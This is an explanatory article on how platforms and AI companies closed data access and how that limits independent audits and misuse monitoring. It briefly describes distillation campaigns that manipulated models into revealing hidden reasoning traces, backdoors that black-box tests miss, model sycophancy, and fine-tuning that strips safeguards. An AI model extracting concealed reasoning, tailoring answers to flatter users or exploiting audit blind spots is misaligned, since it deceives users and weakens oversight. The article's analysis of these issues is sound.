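# Guarding training data and allowing independent oversight of platforms and AI models

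## Why the same data serve model training and independent checks

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text. Much of it comes from social media posts and web pages, and a growing share comes from other models. Researchers, journalists and regulators use the same posts and model answers to find out how platforms and AI systems behave and who misuses them. Since 2018 the large platforms have closed or started charging for many of the channels through which outsiders collected posts, and AI companies withhold parts of what their models produce. They cite privacy, revenue and, increasingly, the need to stop rivals from training on the material.

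### How models learn from text and from each other

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.01. Engineers usually work with the logarithm of the probability, called the log probability or logprob, which is about −0.1 for "Paris" and −4.6 for "Lyon". The log probability of a passage is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens.

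Training begins with a model that guesses at random. A program feeds it real text and computes the loss, which is the negative average log probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. The program then works out which small change to each of the model's billions of internal numbers, called weights, would lower the loss, and makes those changes. The full set of these directions is the gradient. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, facts and programming languages, because these help it predict text. Developers then train it further on smaller, selected datasets, such as good answers to sample questions. Many recent models also learn to write a reasoning trace, a text in which the model works towards its answer before giving it.

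Outsiders access both platforms and models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. A platform's API returns posts and account details. A model's API returns an answer to a prompt, and some have also returned log probabilities.

Distillation is the training of one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, traces the method to Google researchers who developed it in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Today it mostly means prompting a strong model and using its answers as training text. The student learns to predict the tokens in the teacher's answer, just as it would with a web page. If the teacher's log probabilities are available, the student can also learn from the probabilities the teacher assigned to alternative tokens at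 each step. A developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask the teacher and how often, as the think tank CNAS (2026) points out.

Most distillation is ordinary engineering. Google, for example, makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, separates authorized from adversarial distillation in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Authorized distillation happens inside one company or under a permissive licence, while the adversarial kind often breaks the terms of use of the model being distilled. The distinction is less clear in practice, and Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes the use of closed APIs for distillation as a long-standing grey area. Its author helped build the open Olmo research models, which learned partly from closed ones.

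According to the Frontier Model Forum, copiers want reasoning traces most because they show the student model how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Companies therefore usually obscure them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes operators who manipulated the company's models into reproducing this hidden text without breaking into any system.

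### Three stores of data

Disputes about "training data" run together three stores of material, which have different owners and support different checks.

Platforms and publishers hold posts and web pages, most of which other people wrote. Developers train language models on this material, which is also the record of what happened on a platform. In *The Accountability Paradox*, Burnat and Davidson (2025) credit independent access to platform data with helping to expose the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data through a researcher's app. They also credit it with measurements of how far recommendation algorithms amplify partisan content, and with studies of automated moderation.

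An AI company releases its model's outputs when a customer requests them. These include the answer, and potentially the reasoning trace and log probabilities. A rival can train on all of these, and an auditor must also start from them to find out whether the model discriminates, deceives or helps with a cyberattack.

The AI company's own training set is the most closely held of the three. According to Toner, such a set contains trillions of words scraped from the internet, examples written by people for priority uses, rankings of rival answers, and text from other models. A competitor could learn from the selection alone. An auditor can use the set to find where a fault came from. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, cite examinations of widely used public datasets that found hateful and sexual material and images of child abuse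 that earlier users had overlooked. Outsiders cannot examine a secret dataset this way.

AI companies collected posts and pages from others, and they now guard their own outputs against collection.

### Who does the checking, and with what access

Independent oversight means checks by people the platform or model owner does not control. Academics, journalists and watchdog groups study platforms, often to find fraud or influence campaigns (misuse monitoring). Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and specialist organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test some AI models before release. An audit is a narrower check in which someone other than the system's builder runs a planned test against a stated question or standard.

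An auditor's findings depend heavily on what the company lets the auditor see. Casper and colleagues borrow the vocabulary of software testing, in which a "black box" is a system that testers can use but not open. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) refines the scheme. The table combines the two versions.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it adds |
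|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to prompts of the auditor's choosing | Test questions, hand-written attacks, comparisons between similar prompts |
| Black-box with log probabilities or reasoning traces | The numbers behind each token, or the text that preceded the answer | Better estimates of how often a behaviour occurs; a way to tell refusal from inability |
| Model internals ("white-box") | Weights, gradients, the model's internal signals (activations), and the ability to train it further | Stronger attacks, study of what the model represents, retraining that brings out dormant abilities |
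| Documents and logs ("outside-the-box") | Training data, code, internal test results, details of deployment | Tracing a fault to a dataset or a decision; tests aimed at what the company missed |

The boundaries between access levels are a little arbitrary. Charnock and colleagues, for example, count raw reasoning traces as black-box access and log probabilities as "grey-box", a partial view of the internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only black-box API access, usually the same as any customer's.

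Casper and colleagues argue that this is not enough for a rigorous audit. Their most basic reason is that there are so many possible prompts that testers can try only a tiny fraction and have to guess which ones matter. A finite set of queries can prove that a model has a fault, but ruling out faults requires further assumptions. Such tests can also miss backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker has planted in a model.

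With black-box access, an auditor also cannot tell which part of a system produced a response. If a chatbot declines to explain how to make a toxin, the auditor cannot tell whether the model lacks the information, has learned to refuse, or sits behind a separate filter that the company could switch off at any time. Asking the model to explain itself does not resolve this, because language models' explanations often do not match the process that produced the answer. The company can also learn which questions the auditor uses and correct the model's answers to only those questions.

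Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model shifts its answers to suit a user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect answers and look for a slant. With access to the internals, the auditor can train a simple classifier on the model's activations to distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If the classifier fails, the model probably does not represent users' politics internally. This is stronger evidence that it doesn't tailor its answers than a large set of balanced answers would be.

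Casper and colleagues' case is better established for some methods than for others. Attacks that use gradients clearly dominate in image recognition. For language models, they concede that several black-box attacks are competitive, and they call the tools for reading a model's internals imperfect. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an informative audit needs. It argues that such tests examine the actual system, work on any kind of model and carry less risk than deeper access. The two positions are compatible. If black-box access is the minimum, losing even part of it leaves an auditor with little basis for an informative audit.

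### One prompt, two uses

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) includes a prompt resembling those the company had seen in copying campaigns. The prompt tells the model to act as "an expert data analyst" and to support its findings with "complete and transparent reasoning". Suppose someone sends that prompt through the API with a loan application, and the model recommends refusing the loan and gives its reasons in 300 words.

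A rival developer saves a prompt and the model's answer as a training example. A 300-word answer is roughly 400 tokens, and the rival's own model is trained to predict each one. After training on tens of thousands of such examples, it begins to analyse data the way the original model does.

An auditor saves the same pair as evidence. To test whether the model treats applicants differently by ethnicity, the auditor randomly assigns names typical of one group to half the requests and names typical of another to the rest, then compares the refusal rates. A single answer proves almost nothing, and distinguishing a refusal rate of 10% from one of 12% by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference) takes about 3,800 answers for each group, or some 7,700 requests.

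A company cannot tell from a single request which of the two people sent it. Anthropic says its sample prompt may look harmless alone, so it looks for patterns of high volume, repetitive structure, a narrow target and many coordinated accounts. But the loan audit is also large, repetitive and narrow. That leaves evidence about the sender, such as payment details and network addresses. An auditor who registers openly can supply this evidence, but a journalist who wants to see what ordinary customers see would spoil the test by doing so, because the company would have a chance to prepare.

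Other signs of copying are just as ambiguous. Anthropic reports that accounts it linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and to find "censorship-safe" versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. A researcher might well make the first request to test whether a model's explanations are honest, or the second to study political censorship. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that every copying method it lists also has benign uses. Toner expects many possible countermeasures to flag legitimate users by mistake.

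### The companies' case

The most obvious reason companies guard their data and models is money. A platform that sells its posts to AI developers loses a sale whenever a developer takes them for free. An AI company may spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model, and Anthropic argues that distillation lets competitors acquire the resulting abilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. Developers have attempted distillation on a large scale, but how much they gain from it is less certain. Toner considers it unlikely that distillation is the main reason Chinese developers keep pace with American ones, and stresses that it cannot copy a model wholesale. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) wants policymakers to establish how much distillation contributes before they lock in new restrictions.

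Privacy is a separate concern, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal gives platforms some grounds to raise it. People who wrote posts did not agree to let a consultancy or a university collect them, and conversations with chatbots can be even more intimate. The privacy argument would be stronger if platforms applied it evenly, but Burnat and Davidson found that X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta all kept extensive access for commercial partners while limiting access for researchers.

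AI companies emphasize safety most. A copier who wants coding skill has no reason to collect refusals to write malware, so a student model trained on the collected data can learn to code without learning to refuse. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* and OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, both from autumn 2026, are based on this concern. The mechanism is plausible, but safeguards are fragile in any model that its users can retrain. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely removed the safeguards.

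### The auditors' case

Outsiders can trust a company's account of itself only as far as they can check it against other evidence. Brundage and colleagues note that readers can rarely tell from published information the exact conditions of a test, whether its results generalise, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Developers who admit outside assessors can still influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what gets published. These problems can arise without dishonesty, because a firm racing to release a product has reason to stop testing once the results look good, and people who built a system tend to share the same blind spots. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an example of what can happen when regulators rely too heavily on a manufacturer's own certification.

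Auditors need data that the company did not select. On a platform, they need a sample of posts that they draw themselves. To check a model, they need its answers to questions the company did not see in advance, and sometimes the records behind those answers. Companies reply that giving more people access increases the risk of a leak. Casper and colleagues answer that company staff may pose a greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another, while auditors can work under contracts that forbid disclosure.

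Toner sees less conflict between guarding data and allowing oversight than the rhetoric on either side implies. In her view, the public would benefit greatly from seeing test results, the goals a company trains its models to pursue, and its reasons for thinking its precautions are adequate, while competitors would gain little. She makes an exception for architectural details, training recipes and full datasets, which are valuable to rivals. But audits that trace a model's faults to their source need some of this material.

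## How platforms and websites closed their data

Facebook cut back its API in 2018, years before chatbots made posts valuable as training text. Twitter and Reddit began charging for theirs in 2023, when AI developers were already training on their users' conversations. Since then, ordinary websites have also tried to block AI companies' crawlers, which are programs that collect web pages automatically. The dates of these closures and the different reasons companies gave for them help show how much AI explains them.

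### X

Twitter, which took the name X in July 2023, used to be the easiest large platform to study. Bastos (2025), in *Transparent and Accountable Platforms with Open APIs*, describes a public API that opened in 2006 and expanded to several channels. Through one connection to the streaming channel, a researcher could receive every new post that matched a list of keywords, as long as the matches stayed below 1% of all posts on Twitter at that moment. Above that limit, Twitter delivered only a sample. Starting in 2021, an academic channel let researchers search the full archive and retrieve up to 10 million posts a month.

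Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. That December, Fortune (2022) reported, he wrote that he had just learned that OpenAI had access to Twitter's database for training and that he had paused it. On 2 February 2023 the company announced that free use of the API would end a week later. Musk said that "bot scammers & opinion manipulators" were abusing it, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk says Twitter's free API is 'being abused badly'*. Gizmodo (2023) pointed instead to the company's debts. After developers complained, Musk promised a free "write-only" API, which lets a program publish posts but not read them, for bots with good content (Fortune, 2023). This is hard to reconcile with his stated reason, because it would restore the kind of access spammers need while still leaving researchers unable to read posts through a free API.

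Under the new prices, $100 a month bought 10,000 posts and $5,000 a month bought a million. Larger customers needed an enterprise contract, which started at $42,000 a month, according to TweetScout's *What the X (Twitter) API Actually Costs in 2026*. X closed the academic channel the same year. It announced a new research API in January 2024 but had not published any details or a launch date by the end of that year.

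In February 2026 X replaced its monthly plans with payment per use. Roboin's *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (2026) reports that only "for-good public utility apps" keep free access. Duong (2026), in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*, recorded the matching change to the developer terms in April, and a developer guide from October, Ramonov's *X (Twitter) API Pricing* (2026), still lists pay-per-use as the default. According to its price list, X charges half a cent for each post read. This helped small projects, since 10,000 posts now cost $50, but a million cost $5,000. Academics could once collect 10 million posts a month, which would cost $50,000 at this rate, but X caps these plans at 3 million and sends anyone who wants more to its enterprise sales team. Buyers can earn up to 20% of their spending back as credit with xAI,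 Musk's AI company.

### Reddit

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said in April 2023 that AI companies' training on Reddit posts had motivated the decision to charge for its API (Fortune, 2023). From July, Reddit charged $0.24 per 1,000 API requests. More than 8,500 of its communities went dark in protest. Reddit also ended open access to Pushshift, an outside archive that researchers had used for years to search old posts.

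Burnat and Davidson put the cost of a typical research project at about $12,000 a year, assuming 50 million calls. That may be too high for many projects, because they also list a free tier of 100 requests a minute, which allows about 52 million calls a year. A project that qualified for the free tier might have paid nothing, and losing Pushshift's archive probably hurt researchers more than the price did. Reddit opened a programme for researchers in late 2023. Burnat and Davidson could find the outcome of only some applications, and Reddit had approved about 34% of those. They call the figure indicative, because applicants who make their outcomes public are not a random sample.

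Reddit has since gone much further. *Old Reddit could be the next casualty of Reddit's war* (Bell, 2026) reports that Reddit announced plans in August 2026 to retire its public API. At that point Reddit still promised to "continue to support limited public API access". *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the firmer timetable that followed on 30 September. Reddit stopped accepting requests for API access on 31 October. On 13 November it ended its RSS feeds, which let software check a page for new items without logging in, saying that scrapers had come to rely on them. It will start cutting off unregistered apps on 12 January 2027 and close public access in March. Partners with written agreements are exempt, but everyone else, including academics, must rebuild their tools on Devvit, Reddit's platform for apps that run inside Reddit, or reach a commercial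 agreement.

Reddit has also moved to restrict who can read its site. In November 2026 it was moving towards showing its communities only to people who log in, according to Marketplace's *Reddit pivots to a login-only experience* (2026). Each of these steps suggests the earlier ones had not kept scrapers out.

### Meta and TikTok

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, restricted its API after the Cambridge Analytica scandal but kept CrowdTangle, a free tool that showed journalists and researchers which public posts were spreading. It closed CrowdTangle in August 2024 and offered the Meta Content Library, launched the year before, as the fuller replacement. The library had no direct fee at the end of 2024. Applicants needed backing from a suitable institution and applied through ICPSR, a social science data archive at the University of Michigan.

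TikTok never had an open API. In 2023 it launched a research API with demanding entry requirements. Burnat and Davidson report that most approved projects concerned user behaviour or the platform's benefits. They suspect that TikTok favoured such projects, though researchers who expected a refusal may also have chosen safer topics. Other researchers have found serious gaps in the data the API returned.

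### What the licensing deals are worth

Reddit sells access to the posts it has closed to others. It signed a data deal with OpenAI in 2024, and *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal* (Rijo, 2026) describes one with Google. Users own their posts, but Reddit's terms give it a permanent licence that it can pass on to others. News publishers have made similar agreements. The Decoder reported in 2024 that OpenAI had signed several deals worth millions of dollars for the right to display articles and train on them.

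Data licensing brings in less money than the publicity suggests. Reddit includes its licensing income in "other revenue", which was $36 million of its $585 million total revenue in the third quarter of 2025, or about 6% (Reddit, 2025). In the second quarter of 2026, advertising brought in $762 million of Reddit's $805 million total revenue, leaving $43 million, or about 5%, from all other sources, according to EMARKETER's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook*.

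Reddit has more to lose in advertising. Google now answers many searches with AI-written text, so fewer people click through to the source sites. *Reddit, AI, and the Era of Data Silos* (ykevinzhang, 2026) recounts that Reddit reported revenue growth of 53% in October 2026 and its shares fell 29% the next day. Management had warned that daily users could decline because Google was sending fewer visitors. Closing the site to scrapers therefore protects advertising as well as licence fees, and a stricter login rule would make commercial sense even if no one paid for training data.

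### Did AI launches lead to the closures?

Burnat and Davidson argue that platforms restrict outside scrutiny as they come to rely on AI systems for recommendations and moderation. They call this the "accountability paradox". The March 2026 version of their study draws on policies, API documentation and published accounts from January 2018 to December 2024.

The study includes an audit of 19 services that the European Commission has designated as very large under the EU Digital Services Act. Two researchers rated each service against eight provisions of the act's article on data access. They used six levels: "compliant" (100 points), "partial" (75), "medium" (50), "low" (25), "none" (0) and "non-compliant" (−25). The negative score is for policies that a company would have to reverse, such as a demand to review research before publication.

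The two raters initially agreed on 78% of their ratings. Because raters can agree by chance, the study also reports Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). Their kappa was 0.71, which implies a chance agreement of about 24%. This is good by the usual conventions and means that two people can apply the scale in much the same way, though it does not establish that the scale measures access well.

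Social media services scored 32% on average, search engines 45%, online shops 18% and app stores 12%. Parts of the method lower the scores or make them harder to interpret. The raters relied on documents instead of testing the services by applying for data, and they recorded "none" where documentation was missing or ambiguous. Some of their labels do not match the law. For example, the provision they call "independent researcher access" concerns access for regulators. The EU's procedure for requesting non-public data also opened only in October 2025, after the audit period. The finding that platforms gave more to commercial partners than to researchers is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the scoring.

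The causal claim rests on eight pairs of events, all of them less than six months apart according to the study.

| Platform and year | AI event | Restriction in the same pair | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2018 | AI moderation at scale | API cuts | The cuts followed Cambridge Analytica |
| TikTok, 2019 | Worldwide launch of the For You algorithm | No research API | TikTok had no earlier access to withdraw |
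| X, 2021 | Algorithmic timeline as default | Academic API launched with limits | Access grew |
| X, 2023 | Grok chatbot | End of the free API | Grok came later |
| Reddit, 2023 | AI-powered features | API charges, end of Pushshift access | Reddit blamed other companies' AI training |
| Meta, 2023 | Generative AI tools | CrowdTangle closure announced | No evidence beyond the timing |
| TikTok, 2023 | Better recommendation algorithms | Selective research API | Access grew from nothing |
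| Meta, 2024 | Labels for AI-generated content | CrowdTangle closed | Second entry for the same closure |

Musk first presented Grok in early November 2023 (Fortune, 2023), nine months after X ended its free API. Burnat and Davidson list the launch of Grok as the AI event for X and give a gap of under three months, so their pairing is wrong. Musk might have closed the data early because he already planned an AI company, and his quarrel with OpenAI in December 2022 is consistent with that. In that case he would have been keeping training data from rivals, which would not show that X was shielding a working AI system from scrutiny.

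The timing would be weak evidence even if every date were right. Large platforms launch AI features frequently. If a platform launches just one notable feature every twelve months, every restriction will fall within six months of a launch. A proper test would fix in advance what counts as a launch and a restriction, then compare platforms or periods with many launches against those with few. Burnat and Davidson describe their prediction as confirmed, but they checked it on the same events that suggested it.

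### The other motives

Privacy explains the 2018 closures best. Facebook's old API had let apps collect information about their users' friends without the friends' consent. Facebook had ended that kind of access by 2015, but the Cambridge Analytica scandal showed how much data had already leaked, and the company tightened the API further. Privacy does not explain X's 2023 restrictions well, because Musk complained about bots, the posts were public, and anyone with enough money could still read them through the API. Platforms defend giving commercial partners better terms as risk management. Burnat and Davidson reply that universities also sign data agreements and pass security audits, which seems right for large institutions but less so for a freelance journalist.

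Money is the simplest explanation for why X and Reddit closed their data. Both began charging for data they had given away, and Reddit named AI developers as its intended customers. Burnat and Davidson say the prices exceed the cost of answering a researcher's queries. They infer this from the size of the companies and have no figures for the cost of running an API, but it is hard to believe that sending a short public post costs half a cent.

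Hostility to critics is harder to establish as a motive, since no company would announce it. CrowdTangle's closure is the most suggestive case. Closing it brought in no revenue, because the tool was free, and did little for privacy, because it covered public posts. Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* reported in 2021 that Facebook executives had argued over the tool after journalists used it to show how well right-wing commentators did on the site. Meta could reply that an old tool cost money to maintain and that the new library covered more, and the evidence doesn't settle whether hostility played a part. Critics of X and Reddit had been using the same free channels as everyone else, so they lost access whether or not anyone wanted to silence them.

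Platforms closed their data in 2023 partly because other companies wanted the posts to train AI. The platforms' own AI products were a much smaller reason.

### How robots.txt works

Most websites have no API to close. Their owners rely on robots.txt, a plain text file that dates from the 1990s and tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. A simple one might read:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

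User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

Before it collects anything, a well-behaved crawler requests this file from a fixed address on the site and looks for a block of lines headed with its own name. GPTBot, which gathers training text for OpenAI, has a block here, and the single slash after "Disallow" bars it from the whole site. A crawler that does not find its name follows the block marked with an asterisk, so a university's crawler may read everything except the drafts. Nothing in the file enforces these rules, so an operator can ignore them or rename the crawler. 404 Media's *The Backlash Against AI Scraping Is Real and Measurable* reports that Perplexity, an AI search company, was among those caught getting around such files.

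A robots.txt file lists crawlers by name and has no standard way to allow research but refuse AI training. A website owner can list every AI crawler, but there are hundreds, and new ones keep appearing. The alternative is to use an asterisk to disallow all crawlers the file doesn't name, which also excludes academics, small search engines and archives.

AI companies can ease the problem by giving different names to crawlers with different purposes. OpenAI, for example, uses GPTBot for training and ChatGPT-User to fetch a page when a user asks for it. This works only to the extent that companies choose to make such distinctions and keep to them. It does not help with CCBot, the crawler of the non-profit Common Crawl, because both AI developers and academic researchers use Common Crawl's public copies of the web. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, has begun adding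 purpose labels to the robots.txt files it manages for customers.

### How many sites block AI crawlers

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) documented the first wave of blocking. Their group, the Data Provenance Initiative, examined robots.txt files and terms of use for 14,000 web domains that supply three widely used training datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text in these datasets that sites' rules fully barred AI crawlers from collecting rose from about 1% to 5–7%. It rose from under 3% to 20–33% among the most important sources, and from 3% to 45% among news sites. Sites blocked OpenAI more often than any other developer. Longpre told 404 Media that lesser-known companies were "flying under the radar", and that academics who build open models would suffer because sites cannot easily use robots.txt to distinguish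 them from commercial scrapers.

Later studies found that blocking had spread, though they measured it differently. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) checked the million most popular websites in August and September 2025. It found that 10.6% disallowed GPTBot from the entire site, 9.5% disallowed CCBot and 9.1% disallowed Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Only 4.0% disallowed Google's ordinary search crawler, a share that had barely changed since 2023. These figures do not form one series with those of Longpre and colleagues, because they count every site equally, while Longpre and colleagues counted text, which gave a large newspaper far more weight than a small blog.

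The share of sites that restrict AI crawlers also differs widely by kind of site. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites in May 2025. Of the reputable sites, 60.0% disallowed at least one AI crawler in robots.txt, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Developers who obey robots.txt may therefore collect a worse sample of the news than readers can access. The study did not test whether this affects the models.

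The growth in rules against AI crawlers may since have slowed. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), a study of start-ups' websites, cites earlier work by Liu and colleagues, who found that these rules surged at first and then grew more slowly. They also found a small but rising number of sites that invite AI crawlers. Companies that want chatbots to recommend their products have good reason to invite the crawlers.

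Counts of robots.txt files also miss blocking by a site's server, which can refuse a crawler's request whatever the file permits. Cloudflare made this much easier in July 2025, when it announced that it would block AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. It also began testing a system in which AI companies pay for each page they crawl. Default blocking is more effective than a request in robots.txt, and it protects the sites of owners who don't know about AI crawlers. It also means that Cloudflare's classification of a crawler can determine whether a research project gets its data.

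Counts based on public robots.txt files can also be wrong because a site can send different versions to different crawlers. On 1 July 2024 Reddit published a robots.txt that disallowed every crawler. Three days later a consultant at the technical firm Merj used one of Google's testing tools to fetch the file as Google's crawler receives it, and got a version that still allowed indexing. A researcher who downloads the public file would wrongly count Reddit as closed to Google, though Bing, DuckDuckGo and other search engines did lose access.

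The details come from a court filing by SerpApi. Reddit is suing SerpApi for scraping, and SerpApi now accuses Reddit of monopolistic conduct, so its account of Reddit's motives warrants caution. The Merj test is independent of the lawsuit. Masnick and Cushing, who write for the technology blog Techdirt, describe such arrangements as toll booths meant for AI companies but also locking out the rest of the public.

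### Web archives

The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, saves copies of web pages so that people can see what a page contained on a given date. Reddit promised in June 2024 that the Archive could keep crawling its site, but according to SerpApi's filing, Reddit cut it off in August 2025. Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, reported in January 2026 that the *New York Times* was also blocking the Archive's crawlers and that the *Guardian* had limited its access.

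The publishers worry that AI companies will take articles from the Archive when they cannot take them from the source. The concern is reasonable, since a full public copy undermines any restriction on the original. But the Archive could limit bulk downloads and still let people look up single pages. If a publisher blocks the Archive's crawler, the Archive cannot copy the page at all, and no one can save the earlier version after the publisher edits or deletes it.

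## What outside monitoring of misuse has lost

Nobody keeps a register of research that depends on platform data, so estimates of the harm from the closures come from asking researchers. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which defends the right to study technology's effects on society, began asking them as X introduced its new prices in spring 2023. In a letter published by Common Dreams (2023), the Coalition said researchers had told it of more than 250 projects in jeopardy. It also expected at least 76 long-term efforts, such as public dashboards and shared software, to end.

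After that forecast, the Coalition surveyed 167 academic and civil society researchers in September 2023 at the request of Reuters, as Dang reported for the news agency. By then researchers had cancelled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies of X (The Japan Times, 2023). Notes on snurb.info from a conference talk, which seem to describe the same survey, put the affected share at about 60% of all projects.

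These counts are rough. The Coalition has an interest in the answer, researchers who lost a project had more reason to respond, and a "changed" study may only have moved to another platform. But the survey covered existing projects, so it missed studies that researchers would otherwise have proposed since. Josephine Lukito, one of the researchers behind the survey, went much further in *Q&A* (2023), a *Columbia Journalism Review* interview, saying that all research on Twitter had effectively ended. A later survey that she helped write shows that some research continued, but work that needed large volumes of new posts had become very hard to do.

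Botometer is the clearest loss. Researchers at Indiana University built it to estimate whether a person or a program ran a Twitter account, and it became the best-known public tool for finding bots. When a user typed in an account name, Botometer fetched the account's profile and recent posts through the API and compared them with accounts that people had already labelled. Musk had cited Botometer when he complained about bots, and he blamed bots for the end of free API access. Without the API, Botometer could no longer score new accounts, and Lukito called it "effectively defunct".

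Many of the researchers in the September survey planned to move to other platforms, most often Reddit, followed by TikTok and YouTube. Reddit is now also closing its public API, and TikTok's API has had different problems.

### Asking the platform for permission

Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Post-API Age*, studied what replaced the open APIs. Their title builds on "post-API age", a phrase the communication scholar Deen Freelon coined after Facebook's 2018 restrictions. The second "post" refers to the EU Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to give researchers access to public data. The platforms run the application schemes themselves and decide who qualifies.

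The authors recruited volunteers through professional associations and research networks and received 180 survey responses. Between October 2024 and February 2025 they interviewed 19 researchers, 14 of them at universities. Twelve worked in the EU, six in the United States and one in Latin America. Three of the authors labelled themes in several transcripts line by line, agreed on a common list of labels and applied it to all 19.

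The survey asked what had become of each application. The last column below is what remains after subtracting acceptances and refusals.

| Data source | Applied | Accepted | Refused | No decision reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 31 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| CrowdTangle | 21 | 9 | 2 | 10 |
| TikTok | 21 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta Content Library | 19 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| YouTube | 11 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Bing, Google, LinkedIn and Snap | 13 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
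| Total | 116 | 30 | 22 | 64 |

Applicants had received access in about a quarter of cases and were still waiting in more than half. Some received it later, including a few TikTok applicants who had it by the time of their interviews. Mimizuka and colleagues warn that their volunteers do not represent any field or region, so the table is better evidence of long waits than of a general acceptance rate.

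According to the interviews, such schemes are poorly suited to monitoring misuse. A researcher must usually apply for one project at a time and describe it to the company under study. A lab that wants to follow a new scam or rumour cannot wait weeks for a decision and then, in Meta's case, for lawyers on both sides to settle a contract. X turned down a computer scientist who wanted to study hate speech, saying her question fell outside the scope of the EU act, and she found no way to appeal. TikTok rejected applicants from outside universities, shutting out civil society groups, which often hear about abuse first because they work with the people it targets.

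Researchers who gained access faced further limits. Meta let them download posts only from Facebook pages with at least 15,000 likes or followers and from personal profiles with more than 25,000 followers. In a small country, these thresholds can exclude well-known politicians. One interviewee described the secure environment for Meta's data as "barely usable".

A few interviewees saw some good in the upheaval. Scholars had treated Twitter as a stand-in for the whole internet because it was so convenient, and losing it pushed them towards other platforms and smaller, more carefully checked datasets. The interviewees' criticism of the older research is fair, but a small dataset is little use for finding a campaign that spreads its posts over thousands of accounts.

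### TikTok's Saturdays

An API can also return data that look complete but are wrong. Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2024), in *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API*, tried to draw a random sample of the world's TikTok videos. They asked the API for 1,000 videos from each of the 72 months between January 2018 and December 2023, and repeated the request every day for 15 days. They received 577,517 of the 1.08 million videos that these requests should have returned.

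More than 55% of the videos in the sample were dated on a Saturday, compared with about 14% if people posted evenly through the week. Some dates, such as the 15th of the month, had no videos. People may well post more at weekends, but not on that scale, and Corso and colleagues concluded that the API was probably malfunctioning.

Suppose a watchdog uses such a sample to measure how common a type of scam is, and scams make up 2% of Saturday videos and 1% of videos on other days. If posts are spread evenly across the week, the true share is (1/7 × 2%) + (6/7 × 1%), or 1.14%. In a sample that is 55% Saturdays, the estimate is (0.55 × 2%) + (0.45 × 1%), or 1.55%, which is more than a third too high. Collecting more videos does not help, because the error comes from which videos the API returns. The usual margin of error shrinks as the sample grows, so the wrong figure looks more precise. A watchdog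 looking for coordinated posting could make a worse mistake and take the Saturday peak for a campaign.

More than one team's queries had this fault. *Conspiracy theories and where to find them on TikTok* (2024) describes an attempt to avoid it by requesting American videos week by week, which still returned a disproportionate number of videos from Saturdays. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2025) instead used video ID numbers to collect more than 99% of the posts from one hour of 10 April 2024, about five million, along with one minute from every hour of the surrounding day. The pattern of posting over the day looked markedly different from the one Corso and colleagues had obtained. This collection covers only a Tuesday night and a Wednesday, so it cannot show what a normal Saturday looks like.

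TikTok appears to have repaired some errors in its research API in September 2024, but others remained. For *TikTok's Research API* (2025), Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues tested the API the following spring on about 260,000 videos from viewing histories that users had donated. The API at first returned nothing for 70,239 of them and gave no useful reason. The team then scraped TikTok's website and found that about 36% of the missing videos were gone or private. Repeated API requests recovered another 18%. The rest, roughly one in eight of the original 260,000, were publicly visible on TikTok but unavailable through the API.

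Many of the missing videos were advertisements or came from Canada, which the API excludes. TikTok's own announcements were also missing, including a video with more than 30 million views in which its chief executive responded to the bill to ban the app in the United States. Entrena-Serrano and colleagues could not explain about a fifth of the 70,239. Without scraping, they could not have told a deleted video from a withheld one. A researcher who searches by hashtag is worse off, with no list of videos to compare against the results.

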